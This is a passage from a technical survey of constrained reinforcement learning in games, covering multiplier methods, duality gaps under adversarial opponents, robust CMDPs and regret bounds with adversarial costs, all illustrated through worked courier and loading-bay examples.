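where player 1 minimises the payoff and player 2 maximises it. Player 1 pays λ for each unit of its own cost, and so does player 2. The multiplier follows the usual single-agent update, applied to the total cost.

The game stays zero-sum because the shared cost is the sum of a separate cost for each player. Each player receives the other's penalty as a gain but can't influence it, just as in the game with separate limits. If the cost depended on the combination of actions, as the risk of a collision does, it couldn't be split this way. Penalizing both players for the collision would then mean that both could lose at once.

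Ding and colleagues' algorithm learns the transition probabilities from experience and updates both players' occupancy measures and the multiplier after every episode. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs come from a fixed distribution. With high probability, over T episodes of L steps, the regret and the total violation are both at most of order

(|X| + |Y|) L √(T(|A| + |B|)),

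ignoring logarithms, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states of the two players and |A| and |B| are their numbers of actions. Both averages therefore halve when the number of episodes quadruples. The result needs a pair of policies that meets the budget with some slack, and Ding and colleagues say that it also carries over to separate limits for each player.

The violation bound covers only soft violation. The regret bound is weaker than it would be for a single agent, because it compares the players' choices with a constrained equilibrium, and there may be many of those. In the loading-bay game, for any equilibrium (x*, y*), the regret on a day with choices x and y is

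(y* − x) − (y − x*) = 1 − (x + y),

which is the unused part of the hour. Regret is therefore zero whenever the players fill the bay, even if one of them gets all of it. The algorithm also sets the policies of both players, so its guarantee doesn't cover a courier whose rival refuses to pay the penalty.

### Why committing first is a hard problem

In a convex-concave game, the payoff is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. Without shared constraints, algorithms can find a saddle point of such a game efficiently. Tsaknakis and colleagues show that a linear shared constraint can make the problem NP-hard, even when the payoff is strongly convex and strongly concave, the most favourable conditions in the standard theory.

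Their small example is

minimise over x in [0, 1] the maximum over y in [−1, 1] of x² − xy/2 − 4y², subject to x = 2y.

The payoff curves upwards in x and downwards in y. But the constraint forces the second player to choose y = x/2, and substituting this gives

x² − x²/4 − x² = −x²/4.

The first player therefore has to minimise a concave function, although the original payoff was convex in x. With one variable this is easy, because the minimum is at one end of the interval.

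For the proof, x and y become lists of n numbers, and the payoff becomes

‖x‖² + ½ xᵀQy − 4‖y‖² + dᵀx,

where Q is a symmetric matrix with no positive eigenvalues. The constraint x = 2y again cancels the squared terms, which leaves ¼ xᵀQx + dᵀx. The first player has to minimise this over a box in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. A function that curves downwards has its minimum at a corner, and a box in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners. Minimising such functions over a box is a known NP-hard problem, so an efficient method for the constrained game would solve that problem as well.

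A multiplier can still give the exact value here. When the minimiser commits first, Tsaknakis and colleagues write

L(x, y, λ) = f(x, y) − λᵀ(Ax + By − c), with λ ≥ 0,

which charges only the second player. They prove that minimising over both x and λ, with y as the best response, gives the correct value, as long as f is strongly concave in y and every x leaves a feasible y in the relative interior of its set. For a fixed λ, the remaining problem has no shared constraint.

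The difficulty is finding λ. A single agent's dual function is convex, but the game's may not be, because the first player takes the minimum over x of functions that are each convex in λ. The resulting function can have many local minima, and an algorithm that adjusts λ in small steps may stop at one that is not the global minimum.

### When do equilibria exist, and who can find them?

Players who don't know the order of play may settle for a generalised Nash equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) reviews when one exists and when an algorithm can find it.

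Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 that equilibria exist when each player has its own constraint, which may depend on what the others do. His proof assumes that every player always has some permitted response. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues prove a similar result in *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* for players who each control a separate Markov chain but whose costs may depend on everyone's actions. They assume a strong Slater condition, which means every player has a policy that meets its limits with a fixed margin whatever the others do. When the others' policies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary CMDP, and a linear program gives its best response. Every player is within its limits at the resulting equilibrium, but a player may exceed them if another leaves the equilibrium.

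For shared constraints, J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that an equilibrium exists, without having to assume that each player always has a permitted response. His proof requires instead that the set of permitted combinations of choices be convex. Many simple constraints don't meet this requirement. In one of Jordan and Kamgarpour's simulations, two players contribute x₁ and x₂ to a task, and the product x₁x₂ may be at most 0.15. The pairs (1, 0.15) and (0.15, 1) are both allowed, but the product at their midpoint is about 0.33, which exceeds the limit.

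Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that convexity is needed only for each player separately. With the other players' choices fixed, each player's payoff and constraint functions must be concave in its own choice. In their notation, a constraint function must stay above a threshold, so concavity makes the player's set of permitted choices convex. At every point on the boundary, each player must also have a small move that relaxes all the binding constraints. Under these conditions, the joint set of permitted choices can be curved or even split into separate pieces.

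In standard existence proofs, all players respond at once, so their combined strategies can violate the constraints. If nobody is using the loading bay, for example, each player's best response is to take the full hour, and together they exceed it. Jordan and Kamgarpour have the players respond in turn, which keeps the combination of strategies feasible after every response, and show that a full round leaves some combination unchanged.

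Existence doesn't make an equilibrium easy to find. The table summarises the results that Jordan and Kamgarpour review, followed by their own.

| Game | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, convex-concave | Different for each player, and dependent on the other's choice | Computationally intractable |
| Zero-sum, convex-concave | Shared, convex in all choices together | Tractable |
| Any | Shared, convex only player by player | Finding even one feasible point is NP-hard |
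| Potential game | Shared, convex only player by player | About 1/ε³ updates from a strictly feasible start |

The second row is consistent with the NP-hardness proof of Tsaknakis and colleagues, even though their constraints are also linear and therefore convex. Their proof is about finding the best commitment for a player who moves first, whereas the table concerns equilibria. In the loading-bay game, any split of the hour is an equilibrium, but only x = 1 is the rival's best commitment.

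In a potential game, one function Φ changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice. All players are therefore climbing the same hill, even if their payoffs differ. Jordan and Kamgarpour add the same term to every player's payoff,

η Σ log(slack in each constraint),

which falls towards minus infinity as any slack approaches zero. Each player then follows the gradient of its own modified payoff, with steps small enough to keep every combination feasible. After about 1/ε³ updates, at least one of the combinations visited is an equilibrium to within ε.

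The method relies on every player wanting to stay away from the boundary. In a zero-sum game, adding the same term to both payoffs makes the game no longer zero-sum. Adding it to one payoff and subtracting it from the other keeps the game zero-sum but rewards one player for approaching the boundary. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave zero-sum games to future work.

### A duality gap between cooperating players

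Multipliers can fail with two players even when their interests aren't opposed. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which both players receive the same reward. They choose independently between two actions, and their expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

| Reward (cost) | Second player picks 1 | Second player picks 2 |
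|---|---|---|
| First player picks 1 | 3 (0) | 2 (0) |
| First player picks 2 | 2 (0) | 4 (1) |

If the players pick action 2 with probabilities p and q, their expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq and their expected cost is pq. For a given product pq, the reward is highest when p = q. The best permitted choice is p = q = √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which uses the whole budget and gives an expected reward of about 3.09.

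With a multiplier λ, the players maximise

3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(0.5 − pq).

This is linear in p and in q separately, so some pair of fixed actions is always among the best choices. It equals 3 + 0.5λ when both pick action 1, 4 − 0.5λ when both pick action 2, and 2 + 0.5λ when they pick different actions. The larger of the first two values is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. The duality gap is therefore about 0.41.

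A central planner could reach 3.5 by tossing one coin and telling both players to pick action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails. Their expected cost would be exactly 0.5. Players who randomise separately can't do this, because they sometimes pick different actions. If each picks action 2 half the time, all four combinations are equally likely, and they earn only 2.75.

The set of occupancy measures for two players acting as one is convex, but the subset they can produce by acting independently is not. Averaging two occupancy measures in that subset may give one outside it. The courier with a junction on the fast road had the same problem with products of probabilities, but could avoid it with a single coin toss at the depot.

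In the single-agent courier problem, the correct multiplier made the optimal policy one of the policies with the highest penalised reward, but in this game it doesn't. At λ = 1, the constrained optimum has a penalised reward of about 3.09, while the players get 3.5 if they both pick 1 or both pick 2. A primal-dual method gives up some reward if it returns the policies where both pick 1, and incurs twice the permitted cost if it returns those where both pick 2. Averaging the two players' separate policies doesn't help, since it produces the half-and-half policies, which earn 2.75.

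Earlier researchers had reported good experimental results with Lagrangian methods in cooperative games, and Alatur and colleagues don't dispute those results. Their example shows only that the single-agent guarantee doesn't extend to every such game. Their algorithm doesn't use a common multiplier. It starts from a feasible pair of policies, and in each round every player looks for a better policy that keeps the pair feasible while the other's policy stays fixed. Only the player with the largest improvement switches. Each search solves an ordinary CMDP, so strong duality holds for it.

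The algorithm converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, which may fall short of the best joint policy. If both players start by picking action 1, neither can gain by switching alone, so they stay at a reward of 3. They would both have to switch at the same time to reach 3.09.

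## Why does one penalty weight fail when the opponent can attack either reward or safety?

Suppose that only the agent has a budget, but the opponent's actions help decide how much of it the agent uses. If the designer doesn't know what the opponent wants, the agent has to prepare for an opponent who tries to lower its reward and for one who tries to make it exceed its budget. Let σ be the opponent's policy, and let J_r(π, σ) and J_c(π, σ) be the agent's expected reward and cost when the two play π and σ. The problem is then:

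maximise over π the minimum over σ of J_r(π, σ)

subject to J_c(π, σ) ≤ d for every σ.

A policy that meets this constraint is called robustly feasible. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car merging into a busy lane. If the car pushes in, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up to keep it out. Even a rare refusal to yield can cause an accident, so a policy that is safe against average traffic may not be robustly feasible.

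Checking whether a given stationary policy π is robustly feasible is fairly easy. Once π is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP in which the agent's cost is the reward. Solving that MDP gives the highest cost the opponent can cause, and π is robustly feasible if this is at most d. The check relies on the opponent choosing independently in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if the opponent's choices are tied together, as when one weather condition affects every road, even finding the worst case for a single policy can be NP-hard. In either case, finding the best robustly feasible policy is harder than checking a given one.

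### A courier who faces two attacks

The courier again chooses between a fast road and a slow road, with a budget of 0.5. An opponent can now interfere with the fast road. It can either delay traffic, which lowers the courier's pay but endangers no one, or clear the traffic and create a hazard, which leaves the pay at 10 but causes a near miss.

| Courier's reward (cost) | Opponent delays traffic | Opponent creates a hazard |
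|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 4 (0) | 10 (1) |
| Slow road | 3 (0) | 3 (0) |

If the courier takes the fast road with probability p, its worst expected reward is 3 + p, which occurs when the opponent always delays. Its worst expected cost is p, which occurs when the opponent always creates a hazard. The budget therefore limits p to at most 0.5, so the best guaranteed expected reward is 3.5.

The courier never faces both worst cases at once. With p = 0.5, a delaying opponent leaves the courier with a reward of 3.5 and no cost, while an opponent who creates hazards leaves it with a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 0.5. If the courier knew that the opponent only wanted to reduce its reward, it could ignore hazards and always drive fast, for a reward of 4. Because it doesn't know this, it can guarantee only 3.5.

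### Merging two opponents into one

For a single agent, the right multiplier λ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with reward r − λc. The same method fails when an opponent can attack either reward or safety. It would mean solving the scalarised game, in which the opponent tries to minimise the agent's penalised reward.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that this doesn't work. If the agent's policy is π, its Lagrangian in the robust problem is

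min over σ of J_r(π, σ) + λ(d − max over σ of J_c(π, σ)).

The opponent appears twice, and the policy that minimises reward need not be the one that maximises cost. The scalarised game instead uses

min over σ of [J_r(π, σ) + λ(d − J_c(π, σ))],

where one opponent has to do both jobs. One opponent can't do more harm than two specialists, so this value is never below the Lagrangian, and it is usually above it when the specialists would act differently. The agent then prepares for an opponent who is less dangerous than the ones it might meet.

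In the courier's scalarised game, let q be the probability that the opponent creates a hazard. The courier's penalised reward is

3 + 0.5λ + p(1 + (6 − λ)q).

Compared with a delay, a hazard gives the courier 6 more in pay and charges it λ. When λ is below 6, the opponent therefore prefers to delay. When λ is above 6, it prefers to create hazards, and when λ is above 7, the courier avoids the fast road. The value of the scalarised game is

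G(λ) = 3 + 0.5λ + max(0, min(1, 7 − λ)).

| Multiplier λ | Opponent | Courier | Cost | G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delays | Fast | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Delays | Fast | 0 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Either | Fast | 0 to 1 | 7 |
| 6.5 | Hazard | Fast | 1 | 6.75 |
| 7 | Hazard | Either | 0 to 1 | 6.5 |
| 8 | Hazard | Slow | 0 | 7 |

G rises from 4 to 7, dips to 6.5 at λ = 7, and then keeps rising. A single agent's dual function can't have this shape because it is a maximum of straight lines. In the game, the opponent's choice turns each straight line into a minimum of several lines, which bends downwards, and a maximum of such curves can have several local minima.

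The lowest point is 4, at λ = 0, which is 0.5 more than the courier can guarantee. Ordinary training would also end up at λ = 0. The multiplier starts at 0, the opponent only delays traffic, and the courier always drives fast. Since the measured cost is 0, the multiplier never rises. The courier appears to be well within the cost limit, but if the opponent switches to hazards, the cost jumps to 1, twice the limit.

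The outcome depends on where the multiplier λ starts. If it starts below 6, the measured cost is 0 and λ falls to 0. If it starts above 6, small updates bring it to 7, where the courier alternates between the roads and drives fast half the time on average. That average policy is correct, although the game's value of 6.5 is 3 higher than the reward the policy guarantees. An algorithm that searched more thoroughly for the lowest value of G would switch from this safe policy to the unsafe one at λ = 0.

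The scalarised game does work if the same attack is worst for both reward and cost. If a hazard reduced the courier's pay on the fast road to 3.5, the opponent would create hazards at every λ. The lowest value of G would then be 3.25, at λ = 0.5, which is what the courier can guarantee.

### Why the minimax theorem doesn't apply

The merged payoff, J_r(π, σ) + λ(d − J_c(π, σ)), gives the right answer if the agent commits to a policy before the auditor chooses λ and the opponent chooses σ, for the same reason as with a single agent. It can fail when λ has to be fixed first.

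Swapping the order requires the payoff to be convex in λ and σ together, since both are choices made against the agent. It is linear in each one separately, but it contains their product. When the courier always drives fast, its penalised reward is

4 + 6q + λ(0.5 − q).

This function is not jointly convex in λ and q. It equals 4 at λ = 0 and q = 0, and 0 at λ = 20 and q = 1. If it were convex, it would be at most 2 at the midpoint, λ = 10 and q = 0.5, but it equals 7 there.

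A fixed λ prevents the auditor and the opponent from coordinating. Suppose they could choose at random between two plans each day, without telling the courier which they had picked. On 1% of days the opponent creates a hazard and the auditor charges 106 per unit of cost above the budget, paying the same rate for each unit below it. On the other 99% the opponent delays traffic and the auditor charges nothing. The fast road then has an expected value of

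0.01 × (10 − 53) + 0.99 × 4 = 3.53,

and the slow road has the same value, 0.01 × (3 + 53) + 0.99 × 3 = 3.53. If hazards become rarer and the charge rises to match, the value approaches 3.5. The average charge is only 1.06, but all of it falls on days with a hazard, while the courier's pay is almost always the pay of a delayed day. No constant charge can have that effect.

### A separate opponent for cost

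The simpler remedy is to let one opponent minimise reward while another maximises cost. The courier's Lagrangian is then

3 + p + λ(0.5 − p),

and its dual function is 3 + 0.5λ + max(0, 1 − λ). This is convex again, with a minimum of 3.5 at λ = 1, so the duality gap is zero. The multiplier also regains its meaning as a shadow price. If the budget rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the guaranteed reward rises from 3.5 to 3.6.

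The remedy works for every one-step game with finitely many actions, provided that some policy is robustly feasible. If x(a) is the probability that the agent picks action a, the robust problem is the linear program

maximise v

subject to Σ x(a) r(a, b) ≥ v and Σ x(a) c(a, b) ≤ d for every opponent action b,

where x is a probability distribution. Each opponent action has its own budget constraint and therefore its own multiplier. The sum of these multipliers is λ, and their proportions give the mixed strategy of the cost opponent.

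Ganguly and colleagues conclude from the mismatch between opponents that strong duality breaks down, but the mismatch alone doesn't imply this. In the courier's game, the opponents differ and there is no duality gap once each has its own role. Ganguly and colleagues don't give an example of a gap. Their players use deterministic policies, which could produce one for a different reason. A courier who can't randomise has to take the slow road and earns 3, while the dual value is still 3.5, but this gap exists even without an opponent.

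The argument against the scalarised game holds. The proposed method replaces the Lagrangian with a large fixed penalty that applies only above the budget. The experiments compare this method only with one that ignores the constraint, so they don't show how often a learned multiplier would fail in practice.

### Why more steps make it harder

With many steps, a gap can remain even when reward and cost have separate opponents. Most of the evidence comes from robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent prepares for the worst ones. Grand-Clément explains that these closely resemble zero-sum stochastic games, a connection researchers noticed as early as 1973. An opponent who picks an action in a state in effect picks the transition probabilities there. A robust MDP usually fixes these probabilities once, whereas an opponent can react to what has happened. But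 the opponent gains nothing by reacting if the agent's policy is stationary and the opponent chooses freely in each state.

The single-agent proof of strong duality breaks down here, as it does under uncertain transition probabilities, because a policy has a different occupancy measure for each σ. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from this only that strong duality may fail, although Ganguly and colleagues cite it as showing that strong duality generally fails.

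In a single environment, stationary policies can match the returns of any policy with memory. Grand-Clément shows that they can't always do so when the returns come from different environments. One example amounts to an agent facing two doors, only one of which opens. In environment A the left door opens and is worth 1, and in B the right door opens and is worth 4. Each failed attempt halves the value of opening the correct door.

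An agent with memory tries the other door after a failure. If it tosses a coin to choose its first door, it earns 0.75 in A and 3 in B on average. A stationary agent can't remember which door it has tried. To average 0.75 in A, it has to try the left door 60% of the time, and it then averages only about 2.29 in B because it sometimes goes back to a locked door.

### A duality gap with separate opponents

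A loss from forgetting is not yet a duality gap. For that, the best guaranteed reward must fail to be a concave function of the limit. The two-state example of Ma and colleagues has this property, and can be told as a story about the courier's vehicle. The courier earns 1 on each working day, and on any of those days it can ask a garage for a service. If the garage accepts, the courier spends the next day there, earns nothing and then returns to work. The garage accepts with a fixed probability between 25% and 75%, and the discount factor is 0.5. The courier must guarantee that its discounted number of garage visits is at least ρ. (This is a lower limit, but it becomes a budget if each visit has a cost of −1.)

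A garage that wanted to reduce the courier's earnings would accept 75% of requests, and one that wanted the courier to miss its target would accept 25%. If the courier asks with probability x on each working day, it can guarantee

reward of 2 / (1 + 0.375x) and visits of 0.25x / (1 + 0.125x).

Eliminating x gives the best guaranteed reward for a target of ρ,

v(ρ) = 3/(1 + ρ) − 1, for ρ up to 2/9.

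This curve sags below the straight line between its endpoints, so it isn't concave. If the acceptance rate were known, every day would be either a working day or a garage day, so reward and visits would always add up to 2 and the curve would be a straight line. It sags because the guarantee is based on working days at one acceptance rate and garage days at another.

For ρ = 1/9, the courier has to ask with probability 8/17, and its guaranteed reward is 1.7. The dual value is 19/11, or about 1.727, at a multiplier of 27/11. At that multiplier, the courier does best by always or never asking, and the policy that solves the constrained problem is worse than both. But never asking misses the target, and always asking lowers the reward to about 1.45.

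More generally, let h and l be the highest and lowest acceptance probabilities and k = h/l. From the primal and dual values that Ma and colleagues derive, the gap is

ρk / (1 + (1 − γ)(k − 1)ρ) − ρk(1 + γl) / (1 + γh),

as long as some policy can meet the target. It is zero when h = l, because both opponents then do the same thing.

The paper's numerical illustration is faulty. It uses the same probabilities and discount factor but sets ρ = 1, although even a courier who always asks can guarantee only 2/9. The reported gap of 21/22 is therefore not real. It also has the wrong sign, since it puts the constrained value above the dual value, which weak duality rules out. The theorem still holds because any target strictly between 0 and 2/9 gives a real gap. At ρ = 1/9, for example, the gap is 3/110, which is under 2% of the guaranteed reward. Whatever the probabilities and discount factor, the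 gap in this example stays below 9% of the highest possible reward, 1/(1 − γ). The example shows that a gap can exist, but it is little evidence of how large the gaps are in realistic problems.

### Drawing a whole policy before play

The courier can close this gap by tossing a coin once. It asks for a service on every working day if the coin lands heads, and never asks if it lands tails. Its guaranteed reward is the average of 16/11 and 2, which is 19/11, and its guaranteed number of visits is 1/9.

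Against a known garage, a stationary policy could do the same without the coin. Here it would need two different probabilities of asking. The courier would have to ask on 8/19 (42%) of its working days to match the coin's reward when the garage accepts 75% of requests, but on 8/17 (47%) to match the coin's visits when the garage accepts 25%.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, use this idea in the general case. Before each episode, their agent draws a deterministic policy from a list and follows it until the episode ends. They prove that strong duality then holds under the Slater condition. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, because the classical definition lets the agent randomise at every step but not draw a policy beforehand. Both results are correct, since they concern different sets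 of policies.

It matters more whether the opponent can see which policy was drawn. Zhang and colleagues define the value of a mixture as the average of each policy's own worst case, which amounts to letting the opponent see the drawn policy before responding. Suppose the courier has two roads, each worth 10, and the opponent can delay one of them, reducing its value to 4. If the opponent sees which road the courier has drawn, the courier always gets 4. If the draw is secret and each road is equally likely, the courier gets 7 on average. Similarly, if the opponent can place a hazard with a cost of 1 on one road, the expected cost is 1 with a visible draw and 0.5 with a secret one. A safety budget of 0.5 is therefore out of reach under the definition but achievable in practice if the draw stays secret.

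The definition is therefore conservative. Any mixture that meets the budget under it also meets the budget when the draw is secret, but the definition can reject mixtures that would meet the budget only with a secret draw. With separate opponents and the Slater condition, there is no duality gap under a secret draw either. With a secret draw, the expected reward against any one opponent policy is linear in the probabilities of the draw, so the worst-case reward is a minimum of linear functions and therefore concave. The worst-case cost is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions.

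But the opponent may learn the result of a secret draw. If the courier picks one of the two roads and uses it every day, an observant opponent knows from the second day on which road to delay. With γ = 0.9, the courier's total discounted reward is then 7 + 9 × 4 = 43, compared with 70 for tossing a new coin every morning. The list of policies should therefore include some that randomise during play, unlike the deterministic policies of Zhang and colleagues.

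### What memory adds

Grand-Clément shows how to replace the random draw between two policies with a single history-dependent policy that behaves exactly like their mixture in every environment. At each step, it weights the two policies by how likely each was to have chosen the actions so far. In the courier and garage example, the policy decides at random on the first day whether to ask, then repeats that decision on every later working day.

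With memory, the courier can also do better than with the coin, because it can react to the garage. Suppose that with probability 5/9 it asks every working day until the garage accepts once and then never asks again, and with probability 4/9 it never asks.

| Courier's policy | Guaranteed visits | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask with probability 8/17 each working day | 1/9 | 1.700 |
| Toss one coin, then always or never ask | 1/9 | 1.727 |
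| With probability 5/9, ask until accepted once | 1/9 | 1.762 |

The courier can now lose only one day to a garage that accepts readily, and it keeps sending requests to one that accepts rarely. In an ordinary discounted zero-sum game, neither player needs memory to play optimally. But when the agent has to guard its reward and its budget against different attacks, a stationary policy may not be enough.

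### Finding the best response

Restoring duality doesn't make the problem easy to solve. A dual method has to find the agent's best response for each multiplier it tries. For a single agent, this means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. With two opponents, even if their policies are fixed, the agent has to maximise a weighted sum of returns from two different environments, one shaped by the reward opponent and the other by the cost opponent. Grand-Clément reports that this is NP-hard in general for history-dependent policies, even with two environments and equal weights. The dual function may therefore be convex but impractical to evaluate even at a single point.

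Dynamic programming, the usual shortcut, also fails. It stores one value for each state and improves the policy greedily, by picking the action that looks best given those values. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the weighted combination of worst-case reward and worst-case constraint value, no update of this kind can in general both converge to the combined value of every policy at the rate γ and make greedy choices optimal. A single combined value for each state omits information that the opponents' choices depend on. The reward opponent steers towards states where future reward is low and the cost opponent towards states where future cost is high, but two states with the same combined value can differ in both future reward and future cost.

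They find an exception. Suppose that at each step the opponent chooses the next state with probability β, and that there is a fail state the agent can never leave, where it earns no reward and no credit towards its constraints. An opponent attacking reward and one attacking safety would both send the agent there whenever they can. The best response then solves an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ(1 − β) instead of γ, which is about 0.90 when γ = 0.95 and β = 0.05. One combined reward is enough here, as in the courier's game with the low-paying hazard, because the same attack is worst for both reward and safety.

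## What can be guaranteed when an opponent changes the costs over time?

An opponent can also set new rewards and costs between episodes. Researchers call these adversarial, meaning that they can change arbitrarily and may depend on what the agent has done before. The term also covers changes without a hostile opponent, such as shifts in weather, prices or other drivers' habits that no fixed distribution describes. The transition probabilities stay the same, and the agent chooses its policy before it sees the new episode's costs.

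Suppose the courier's fast road is either busy, with a cost of 1, or quiet, with a cost of 0, and this can change every day. The slow road always has a cost of 0. The rewards are still 10 and 3. The budget of 0.5 now limits the average cost over many days.

### Regret and violation in hindsight

When rewards and costs keep changing, there is no single V* to compare the agent with. The usual yardstick, which Germano, Stradi and colleagues (2023), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, also use, is the best fixed policy in hindsight. Let J_r,t and J_c,t be the expected reward and cost in episode t, and let OPT be the highest average reward over T episodes of any single policy whose average cost over those episodes is at most d. Then

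regret = T × OPT − Σ J_r,t(π_t), and violation = Σ (J_c,t(π_t) − d).

An algorithm succeeds if its regret and constraint violation are both sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than T, because their averages then shrink towards zero. This is soft violation, so safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones.

For the courier, OPT depends on the share q of busy days. If q is at most 0.5, taking the fast road every day is within budget and earns 10. If q is higher, the best fixed policy takes the fast road with probability 0.5/q and earns 3 + 3.5/q, which falls to 6.5 when every day is busy.

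### A change halfway through

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that no learner can keep both regret and violation sublinear against every opponent. The courier's problem shows why. Traffic is busy for the first half of the T days, and the courier drives fast on a share p of those days.

If the second half is quiet, the best fixed policy drives fast every day. It earns 7 more than the courier on each of the courier's slow days, so the courier's regret is at least 3.5(1 − p)T. If roadworks instead give both roads a cost of 0.5 in the second half, the courier can't make up for any earlier excess, and its violation is 0.5(p − 0.5)T. The courier can't tell these cases apart during the first half. Setting p = 1 to avoid regret in the first case leads to a violation of T/4 in the second, while setting p = 0.5 to avoid violation in the second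 leads to a regret of at least 1.75T in the first.

The original proof works without the roadworks. It lets the opponent react to the learner and requires the average cost to stay within budget in the long run, not only on one final date. In the courier example, the opponent keeps traffic busy until the courier's overall share of fast days is at most 75%, then makes it quiet for as many days as that busy stretch lasted, and repeats. After each cycle, half of all days have been busy, so the best fixed policy would have earned 10 a day. The courier has driven fast on at most 7/8 of the days and has earned at most 9.125 a day. If the courier's share of fast days never falls to 75%, traffic stays busy and the average cost ends up at 0.75 or more.

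### What a player can force

David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem shows what a player can guarantee in such repeated games. The player chooses a closed, convex target set of average rewards and costs. The player can make its averages converge to this set against any opponent if, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a reply whose expected reward and cost lie in the set. If one of the opponent's mixed strategies has no such reply, the opponent can keep the averages away from the set by playing that strategy every round.

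Although the player can choose its reply to each mixed strategy separately, it doesn't need to know which one it faces in the actual game. When its averages are outside the set, it only needs to push them back in one direction. Every outcome is a single number when measured along that direction, so by the minimax theorem there is one mixed action that works against everything the opponent might do.

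The courier can guarantee an average reward of at least α at an average cost of at most 0.5 as long as α is at most 6.5, the lowest value of OPT. Mannor and colleagues credit Nahum Shimkin with proving in 1994 that a player can attain this worst-case value in constrained stochastic games, where the state also changes. They cite a 2004 paper by Mannor and Shimkin for more on such games with long-run average costs.

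A policy that reacts to past costs can guarantee more than any fixed policy. The courier whose opponent could either delay traffic or create a hazard could guarantee only 3.5 with a fixed policy. If the budget applies to the average cost over many days, the courier can guarantee almost 4 by driving slowly when its average cost so far is above 0.5 and fast otherwise. Up to its last slow day, at least half of the days were fast ones with a hazard, on which it earned 10, so it had earned an average of at least 6.5 a day. Since then it has driven fast and earned at least 4 a day.

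If the opponent doesn't choose the most harmful costs, the courier should also be able to do better than the worst-case value. Mannor and colleagues prove that a player can always attain the lower convex hull of OPT, which is the highest convex function of the opponent's action frequencies that never exceeds OPT. With a single constraint, no continuous target above this hull is attainable. For the courier, the hull is 10 − 3.5q, so when half of the days are busy (q = 0.5) it can guarantee 8.25, while the best value in hindsight is 10.

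The method uses calibrated forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if traffic is busy on about 70% of the days for which it predicted a 70% chance of busy traffic, and likewise for every other prediction. Each day the courier plays the best constrained reply to the forecast. Over the days with the same forecast, the courier stays within budget on average and earns what the best fixed policy for those days would have earned. In the sequence that turns quiet halfway, the courier earns about 6.5 a day in the first half and 10 in the second, an average of 8.25.

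Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient way to make calibrated forecasts in general. *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) aims for the same convex-hull target, and notes that the best reply to a given mixed strategy can be found by solving a convex program, or a linear program if the limits are linear.

The hindsight target is attainable if the opponent can change only the rewards. The set of permitted policies then stays the same, and each policy's average reward is linear in the opponent's action frequencies. OPT is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex and equals its convex hull.

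### Adversarial rewards

Much of the research on adversarial CMDPs therefore assumes stable costs, which are either known in advance or drawn from a fixed distribution that the agent can estimate. According to *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024), Qiu and colleagues developed the first primal-dual method for this setting in 2020, and it achieves sublinear regret and constraint violation.

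Results for large state spaces came later. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gave the first sublinear bounds for linear CMDPs, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in a known list of features. Both bounds grow as T^¾. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) reaches √T in a related model with a known cost function, but its algorithm's computing time grows with the number of states.

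With stable costs, an agent can even stay within budget in every episode, provided it starts with a known safe policy. Before each episode it chooses at random between that policy and the one it wants to try. If the safe policy's expected cost is at most b, and a pessimistic estimate puts the other's at w, which is above the budget d, the agent follows the safe policy with probability

(w − d) / (w − b).

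Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the new policy might cost 0.9. To stay within the budget on average, a safe policy with a cost of 0.4 has to run in 80% of episodes, while one with a cost of 0 has to run in only 44%. Exploration is slow when the safe policy has little slack, because the new policy can run in only a few episodes.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) therefore has the agent first look for a safer policy while staying within the budget. If the known policy has slack ξ₀ and the largest possible slack is ξ, regret is of order √T/ξ + 1/(ξ₀ξ). The earlier bound, from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025), was of order √T/ξ₀² for slacks below 1. Ignoring constants, with ξ₀ = 0.01 and ξ = 0.5, the factor on √T falls from 10,000 to 2, and the known policy's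 small slack adds a fixed 200. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors.

### Adversarial costs

If the costs are adversarial too, the impossibility result applies, so any guarantee must be weaker. Germano and colleagues, who were the first to study adversarial costs in CMDPs, guarantee only a fraction of the best reward. Suppose some safe policy has a slack of at least ξ in every episode, and no policy can exceed the budget by more than L, the number of steps. An agent could follow the safe policy with probability L/(L + ξ) and the highest-reward policy otherwise. The safe policy's slack would then offset the other policy's excess in every episode, and the agent would receive at least ξ/(L + ξ) of the best reward.

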